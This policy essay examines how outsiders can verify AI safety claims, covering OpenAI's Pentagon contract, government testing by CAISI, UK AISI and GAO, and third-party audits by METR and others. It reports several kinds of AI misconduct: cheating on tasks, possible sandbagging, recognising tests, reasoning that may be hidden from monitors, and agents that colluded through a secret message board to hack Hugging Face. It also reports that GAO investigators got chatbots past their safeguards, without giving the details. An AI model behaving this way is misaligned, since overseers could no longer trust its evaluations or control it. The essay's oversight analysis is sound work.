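Mulligan had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms. None had been published by 3 March, when she told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." When The Intercept asked for specific clauses, an OpenAI spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements, and the Pentagon didn't reply.

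Rozenshtein called OpenAI's position "bizarre" and "not sustainable", and said there was "nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract". He offered two explanations for the company's confusing statements. OpenAI might know the red lines were fake and have written the contract for publicity, or it might sincerely understand the contract differently from the Pentagon, in which case its assurances would still be misleading.

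OpenAI may have an innocent reason for the secrecy. thezvi thought Anthropic was wise not to publish its contract terms without the Pentagon's permission, and OpenAI presumably faces similar limits. But OpenAI did publish the clauses it thought would reassure people. An outsider should therefore treat those clauses as Milgrom's buyer treats the facts a salesman chooses to share, and assume the unpublished ones are probably less reassuring.

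Outsiders couldn't easily look up the agreement either. OpenAI didn't say what type of contract it was, which Lawfare said made any analysis incomplete. The Pentagon's earlier awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transaction agreements", a flexible type of deal that doesn't have to appear in the government's public spending database, according to Poulson.

### What rested on OpenAI's word

OpenAI put more weight on its technical and staffing arrangements than on the contract. It said these arrangements would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines, but outsiders had only OpenAI's description of the arrangements.

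OpenAI calls the protections around the model its "safety stack." They include classifiers, programs that flag or block forbidden requests. OpenAI said it kept full discretion over the safety stack and would not supply a "guardrails off" model. It did not publish what the classifiers look for or their error rates. Classifiers may also struggle with limits that depend on context. If an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks for patterns, the software may be unable to tell whether the phones belong to Americans or whether a broker sold the data.

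Under the second protection, OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". The company didn't say how many people this involved, what they would see, or whether they could stop anything. The Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, so a small team couldn't watch much of their use directly. Altman reportedly told employees on 3 March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

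Finally, the models would run only in cloud data centres, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. The design makes it easier to cut off a system that goes wrong, but Bloomberg Government pointed out that cloud networks could run automated decision-making too. It also reported that OpenAI's models were due to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms in a separate Pentagon competition. OpenAI considered this use consistent with its policies, though reasonable people could disagree about whether it counts as directing a weapon.

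Google, which reached its own agreement in April, also says that it opposes the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it accepted "all lawful use" and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting by The Information, summarised in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, complained that the company "can't veto usage". If both accounts are right, OpenAI kept a power that Google gave up, and the public could not have learned this from the two companies' red lines.

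OpenAI said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to discover the violation and then be willing to anger a very powerful customer. Anthropic's experience shows the risk of doing so, because the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, permanently blocked one version of the label and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless", as reported in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the rulings involved different laws. Judge Lin's ruling depended on a law that requires a bad motive, while the appeals court held that the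 law in its case does not require one.

The appeals court's reasoning could also affect OpenAI. The majority found that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail during an operation (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). OpenAI has a similar ability because it controls its safety stack. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's arrangement, whereas it never accepted Anthropic's final position, but the ruling still gives suppliers a reason to enforce their limits less strictly. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit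 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

### The documents from the lawsuit

In September, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records but allows the government to withhold secrets.

An expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, numbered P00003, required OpenAI to deliver "Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

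Biddle, who reported the story, asked whether this was the final text. The government's lawyer in the case confirmed it was the signed contract. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard the confirmation. Within days the lawyer said it "was not the final version of that document" and that the "correct document" would follow, but didn't say when. A Pentagon official promised to explain the mix-up and then stopped answering.

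OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had "never agreed" to such language, had rejected it in a draft, and had got the Pentagon to remove it. The Pentagon's denial was narrower. It said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which would still be true if a superseded contract had contained it.

OpenAI's version may well be right, because agencies do release wrong documents by mistake. If so, the company deserves credit for privately resisting a demand that the public knew nothing about. The phrase is also ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took it to mean "little or no safeguards". But the ordinary ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for an air strike, so any model for military planning would have to refuse less often, and it could still refuse to cross the three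 red lines.

The final wording would settle part of this, but outsiders can't read it. The contract update of 27 February has a section with the same heading as the one that defined the Mission Models, but the government redacted all of its text. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released the "correct document" since, and no court ruling on the request was known as of late November. Until either happens, outsiders have a document that a government lawyer first confirmed and then disowned, and two denials they can't check.

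Other pages partly supported OpenAI's account of its safeguards. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported that the February update provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". The clause describes their job as helping government staff install and use the system, not policing it. The update also has a section called "System Oversight", which is some evidence that the parties agreed on more than a press release, but the government blacked out the whole section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

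The papers also show that all four companies agreed in 2025 to a form of private attestation, in which they would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and forecast the risks of future ones. Khlaaf objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead. The briefings may still be useful to the Pentagon, but the public doesn't see them.

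### From the wording to the use

Publishing two paragraphs of the contract let critics find the data-broker gap almost immediately, and OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new wording within three days of the announcement. The critics didn't need security clearances, and it is hard to see what an enemy could have learned from the clause. Senator Wyden, by contrast, spent two years warning about a surveillance law whose secret interpretation he couldn't describe.

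The criticism probably wasn't the only cause. *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reported that uninstalls of ChatGPT had risen by nearly 300%, and Altman admitted to his staff that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A military contractor without millions of ordinary customers might have ignored the same objections. But without the published text, critics would have had little to support their objections except general distrust.

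Even the complete contract wouldn't show whether the Pentagon follows it. Suppose an officer asks the model to identify people who attended a protest. The amended clause probably prohibits this if those people are Americans. Anyone checking whether the prohibition works would need to know whether the model refused, whether a classifier flagged the request, whether an OpenAI employee saw the flag, and what happened next. The Pentagon and OpenAI might be able to publish a summary of some of this evidence.

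OpenAI may not have this evidence either. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the military had used Anthropic's technology in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. According to The Intercept, an American air strike killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude was involved, he said he didn't know. According to thezvi, Anthropic had engineers in place who could monitor what users asked the model. OpenAI can keep its promise to verify its red lines independently only if its engineers can see more than Anthropic's could.

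## What do outsiders learn when a government body tests the models?

OpenAI promises to verify the limits on a deployment that earns it money. Government testers don't have that conflict of interest, which is partly why companies like to mention them. When Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give American government scientists access to its unreleased models, it called such testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*. But people who never see the results have little basis for that trust.

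### How the testing works

In the United States and Britain, government testing of frontier models is mostly voluntary. A company gives the testers a model, often some weeks before release, and the testers report to the company and to their own government.

UK AISI described its testing methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It planned to start with automated tests, such as questions with known answers and tasks in simulated computer systems. These take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results were worrying, experts would spend another week or two probing the model by hand. The most serious cases would take several more weeks and could include experiments that compare people using the model with people using existing tools, such as a search engine. The White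 House framework allows at most 30 days, which could be too short for all of this.

The testers need more access than a customer gets. UK AISI asks for the company's own test results and for a version of the model without its trained refusals, because refusals can hide what the model can do. To guard against rushed or biased conclusions, it designs the tests and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, before it receives the model.

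Governments can also draw on secret knowledge of real threats. A university biologist might see that a model answers questions about a pathogen correctly, while a government tester might know whether the answers would solve a problem that has held back an actual terrorist group. This is the best argument for government testing and a good reason to keep some of the results secret.

UK AISI thought the science was too immature for its tests to certify a system as safe. The methods have probably improved since, but testing agents is still difficult. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, gave the example of a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, which can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

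Outsiders learn the results of even a good test only if someone agrees to publish them. The testers might publish them if the officials above them allow it. The developer might also mention the findings in its system card, the document companies usually publish with a new model, but the developer chooses what to include.

### The American centre goes quiet

The US government used to publish test results for named American models. In late 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, set up under President Biden, and its British counterpart released joint reports on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in September 2025 published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique,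 DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an American agency, CAISI had an obvious interest in that result, but it published enough detail for other researchers to challenge it.

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on testing. CAISI continued to test models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. The Commerce Department also deleted its 5 May announcement that Google, xAI and Microsoft would provide models for testing before release, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

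Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that this would help American developers compete. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The administration could then publish its rules and keep any secret details in the annex.

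Ten days later, Representative Ro Khanna sent a letter (Khanna, 2026) asking the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, why CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His press release, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), says the subject was absent from CAISI's latest work, so CAISI may still have been publishing some material. Readers are less likely to notice a dropped subject than a complete halt, because they still get a report.

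The Commerce Department has a poor record of answering such questions. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years or produced "a single responsive document". House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), her statement, doesn't mention the testing centre, but her committee handles legislation about it.

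Outsiders haven't learned much from a lawsuit either. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records of the White House testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office has also become more secretive. It took its annual reports off the public internet, including some that had been available for years, although the law requires it to publish them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is plausible, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) also reported that the Pentagon had cut the office's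 staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. Without the reports, outsiders will find it hard to judge how much those cuts have damaged the testing.

### Who the testers answer to

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. AP cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, which outsiders would have no way to notice while the centre publishes nothing.

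The centre was already in a weak position to resist political pressure. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been doing the job alongside his own.

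The centre doesn't have much money either. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan, and said UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

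Some people therefore think that moving the centre closer to the White House would help, by making it more prominent and perhaps better funded. Events in June partly support this view. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came from a struggle between officials and business leaders the president listened to. A centre with better access to the president might have had more influence.

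British testers are also close to their government. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. UK AISI still publishes, so being close to political leaders doesn't necessarily stop a testing body from informing the public.

A greater danger is that the officials who control publication also want the technology to succeed. President Trump has said his new Super Intelligence Force will keep the United States dominant in AI. Its members include Emil Michael, who negotiated the surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract on the Pentagon's behalf. Officials with those goals might take a warning from the testers seriously and still have good reasons not to publish it.

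### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI publishes results for named models, including some that can cause serious harm. In April 2026, for example, it reported on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. In one test, the model had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

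Readers can see from these numbers that the model improved on its predecessor but still failed more often than it succeeded. They can also calculate that three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). UK AISI added that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

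The report didn't include the network or full transcripts of the attempts, so an independent researcher couldn't repeat the test and would have to trust UK AISI's count of the successes. The test also measured only what the model could do when testers told it to attack, not how well Anthropic's safeguards would stop a customer who gave the same instructions.

American officials have also described a test of Mythos, but less usefully. An anonymous official said the model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Warner said it "broke into almost all" of the classified systems. They may have been describing the same exercise, but finding vulnerabilities is very different from breaking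 in. Officials can't safely say much more about real systems. UK AISI largely avoids this problem by testing models on invented networks, so it can publish a success rate without exposing a real network.

Developers' documents also suggest that UK AISI has been more useful than CAISI, or at least more visible. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing or found problems that nobody was willing to publish.

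But UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A company that dislikes one report could refuse access to its next model. A foreign government can also interfere, as the White House showed in September. These pressures could make the institute more cautious about what it publishes, even if nobody asks it to be.

### An auditor that works for Congress

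The GAO doesn't need the White House's permission to publish, because it works for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for the tests that produced proposals for terrorist attacks. They didn't tell the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. They randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty attack scenario and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid.

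All four platforms resisted somewhat, refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got round these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's summary of the tests, *Artificial Intelligence*. The information wasn't new, but the platforms combined it into plans within hours, work that GAO thought would otherwise take weeks or months. After its own research, site visits and consultations with experts, GAO judged the plans largely viable. They contained some mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

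GAO finished its report in October and released it on 18 November without the prompts, the techniques for defeating the safeguards or the details of the attacks. It also didn't say which platform had produced which plan. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, describing a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all.

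All four companies said they were improving or had strengthened their safeguards, and some criticised the tests. Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results couldn't support a comparison between platforms. GAO agreed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). But a single success shows that an outsider can defeat a safeguard, and GAO succeeded on every platform it tried. GAO would need many more trials to say how often this happens.

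Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots were more useful than an internet search. This is a stronger objection, because GAO didn't have a second team try to plan the same attacks without AI. GAO acknowledged such a comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Its results therefore show that the safeguards failed, but not how much danger those failures added.

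OpenAI complained that the report didn't clearly separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own research. It also said it had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer answers. GAO didn't independently verify this in its report, and the public can't check it without the prompts. GAO could rerun the requests itself and publish only the number of refusals.

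Because the report doesn't name the four platforms, a customer such as a hospital can't use it to choose between them. But naming them might have led attackers to target whichever looked weakest, and a single test of each couldn't support a fair ranking.

Congress could also discuss the report openly because it was public. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests and is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is preparing hearings on AI, according to CBS News.

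### What "the government tested it" conveys

Suppose a company says only that the government tested its model before release. An outsider learns that the model was released after testing, but not what the tests found. How much this should reassure her depends on what officials would have done if the tests had gone badly.

In this illustration, the tests detect 60% of unsafe models, and the outsider starts out 80% confident that the model is safe.

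| What officials do about dangerous models | Unsafe models they stop | Her confidence after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Stop nine in ten of those the tests detect | 54% | 90% |
| Stop two in ten of those the tests detect | 12% | 82% |
| Stop models for reasons unrelated to safety | The same share as safe models | 80% |

The first two rows assume that officials never stop a safe model. If the outsider considers these two rows equally likely, her confidence should rise to about 86%. The government could show which row applies by publishing who can stop a release and on what grounds.

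The testers seem to have lacked influence over the restrictions on Mythos and Fable, which shows how the scenario in the third row could happen. If officials restrict models because of commercial lobbying or a feud with a company, outsiders can't infer much about a model's safety from a lack of restrictions.

The scope of the tests matters just as much. UK AISI has concentrated on the most harmful risks, such as help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. A model could do well on those tests and still invent sources in an intelligence report.

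An outsider could also give some credit for repairs made after the tests without seeing the details of the flaw, but she would at least need to know that the testers found one and that the fix worked when they retested it.

She would also need to know which version the testers examined. The model on a classified network may differ from the one the company sells to the public, and the Pentagon has asked for models that seldom refuse. If they tested only the public version, their results would be weak evidence of how well the military version's safeguards hold.

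## What does a confidential third-party audit add?

Government testers mostly examine the model, but an auditor can also examine the company that built it, including its training records, its internal tests and what its employees say in private. OpenAI and Anthropic already invite outside organisations to do parts of this work, usually under confidentiality agreements. Some of these organisations have published their findings, so the public can judge what these checks add to a briefing.

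### What an auditor does that a committee doesn't

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued partly that the model couldn't reliably hide its plans from people reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This evidence would be weaker if training had taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its writing. Anthropic initially said that any such pressure in training had been negligible. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do without human help, asked for details. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its argument, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

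Few legislators would have known to ask the question, and a legislative committee would probably have accepted Anthropic's first answer. METR found the problem because it wrote its own questions and had staff who knew which answers mattered.

Auditors can also choose the tests and read the records behind the scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. To see whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly, Apollo led it to believe that a high score might stop its release. The model still answered correctly. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52% of the samples, found signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it has the goals its developers intended), compared with 0% in a control condition. Legislators who saw only the score would not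 have known that the model may have behaved well partly because it thought somebody was checking.

Interviews let an auditor compare a company's official answers with what its employees believe. METR asked to speak to Anthropic staff who hadn't seen the company's answers to its questions. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR conducted only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is weak evidence.

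Finally, an auditor has to sign a written conclusion. If a model that METR judged safe later causes a disaster, people can check the review to see what METR missed. A legislator who attends a briefing usually leaves no such record.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

"Independently audited" can describe anything from a week of testing to permanent monitoring. Brundage and colleagues use their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such audits apart.

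| Level | What the auditor does | What still rests on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time | Much of what the company says about the system, and most of what happens elsewhere in the company | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
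| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and covers all the relevant systems and processes | That the company isn't making a determined effort to deceive | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Monitors continuously and can rule out any deception big enough to matter | The auditor's own skill and honesty | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices", so most outside assessments fall short of it. Most assessors work from public information and products that anyone can use. When developers give deeper access, they negotiate the terms case by case and strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. For now, an outsider who hears that a frontier model has been audited should therefore assume that the auditor had to take much of the company's account on trust.

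Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments and could benefit from greater demand for audits. But their criticism of current practice is more believable because it partly applies to their own work.

Even a thorough audit can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A company that defends a current deployment by citing an audit from months earlier should at least be able to say what has changed since.

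### Who pays, who chooses and who approves the report

An auditor can be honest and still depend on the company it audits. Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from the company's contracts.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. This rules out paying for favorable findings, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but it does accept free use of the companies' models for its experiments. That use was worth about $400,000 in a single investigation of OpenAI in 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning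 and collaboration* (2026).

Auditors who refuse company money need another source of funding. An article in Tech Policy Press describes charitable funding as too unpredictable and too small for the job, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make it harder for a company to punish an auditor by cutting off its income. But it also proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, help set up the fund, so the industry as a whole might still influence the auditors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments only "where appropriate", which seems to let the companies decide when to have them.

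Companies also choose their auditors, which matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an auditor approves every safe system and one in five unsafe systems. If a company publishes a favourable report from this auditor, an outsider who was 80% confident that the system was safe should become 95% confident. Now suppose the company can secretly hire three such auditors, who make their mistakes independently, and publish only the best report. An unsafe system would then get at least one favourable report 49% of the time, and the outsider's confidence should rise only to 89%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around for auditors. Requiring a company to announce each audit when it begins would also help.

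The contract terms can restrict assessors more than the payment does. One of OpenAI's excerpts requires assessors to submit anything they want to publish for written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, but the excerpt doesn't limit the review to those grounds. It defines confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and any work the assessor produced with them. Another excerpt makes the contract terms confidential too, so an assessor might need permission to explain why its report was late or incomplete.

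These restrictions loosen once a model is on sale. Under one excerpt, researchers can publish non-commercial work on the public version without approval. But a version built for a classified network might never go on general sale. If the same terms applied to it, an assessor's findings could stay confidential for years, and trade secrets indefinitely. OpenAI hasn't said what terms, if any, it offers outside assessors for classified work, where government secrecy rules would also apply.

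The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations that includes METR, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency with a standard called AEF-1. A small organisation that badly wants access may struggle to refuse a restrictive contract by itself, but refusing is easier if its rivals would refuse the same terms.

Auditors also worry about losing access in future. METR admitted that during the 2026 investigation it was conscious that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It said this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, which other organisations in the same position may not do. A legislative committee has less reason to worry because it can use a subpoena to compel a company to cooperate.

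### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's own reports on the risk of sabotage are the best-documented examples of confidential checking that leads to a public conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company might later adopt.

For that first review, METR received the full report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from the company's tests and answers to its checklist of assumptions. It compared the full report with the public version. Anthropic had cut details of how it trains its models, how it filters their training data and how they differ from each other, and marked each cut. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance, because publishing the details would plausibly have helped competitors and done little for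 safety.

An auditor can usefully confirm whether redacted text supports a company's claims, because readers can't see that text. In the OpenAI contract documents, the government blacked out a section called "System Oversight", and nobody independent has said whether the hidden text supports the company's claims. METR could say which of Anthropic's redactions mattered to its own conclusions. They concerned the differences between models, including an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a mention of the estimate to the public report. But METR couldn't verify the estimate, so both METR and readers had to trust Anthropic for it.

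METR agreed that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, but it thought Anthropic had been overconfident on some points. For example, the model might be able to do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and it might recognise a test without showing any sign of it. An early draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's complaints between the two versions, so the confidential stage led to improvements.

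The next review, of the newer Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. Anthropic showed METR the full text, including five passages it had cut from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged Anthropic's public reasons for the cuts mostly fair, though it thought part of one hidden passage could have been published with little harm. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections to the evidence.

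One concern was that Opus 4.6 may be able to tell when it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Anthropic hadn't analysed this in enough depth. METR also had its own evidence from measuring what the models could do. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous version, although it warned that its checks on the two models weren't identical.

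The other objection was about the model's capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic's system card included the original answers, so a patient outsider could have found them, but most readers would have seen only the final result of 0 out of 16.

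In May, METR (2026) returned to the survey evidence while reviewing Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would not have known about the missing answer or that METR had relied on evidence beyond Anthropic's.

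Some of METR's reasoning still rests on material that readers can't check. It marked several objections to the Opus 4.6 report as resolved by private correspondence. In one case, Anthropic explained why the model had become less likely to refuse to help with AI safety research, and METR dropped the point without passing on the explanation. METR kept another point in its review as a minor issue. On that point, Anthropic privately told METR that one of the company's experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed. That made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes. METR told readers about the problem, but they can't estimate how large the error was.

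Anthropic also had the right to veto the Opus 4.6 review. It didn't use that right, and METR reported only one change from Anthropic's pre-publication check, which was to reword a minor point. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already been using it for weeks without a major incident. An auditor couldn't count on hearing about incidents with a model that runs only on a classified network, so the same review would justify less confidence. Anthropic considered the risk that a model might sabotage decisions inside a major government. METR mostly agreed that Opus 4.6 added little to this risk, but thought the argument relied too heavily on evaluations that the model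 might have recognised as tests. METR's review covers Anthropic's reasoning but not how any ministry uses the model.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in August in a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026).

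The investigators had far better access than Congress. OpenAI's reply to two House Democrats left out the log of the hack, but the investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could tell the public that roughly 1,200 agents had used a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI kept control of the investigation's scope. It set the dates that the investigators could examine and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had asked them to add. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training. The investigators couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation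 requires access to all the models involved and the ability to search their training data.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators accepted some. In return, the investigators had secured the right to describe the terms of their access. Their report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

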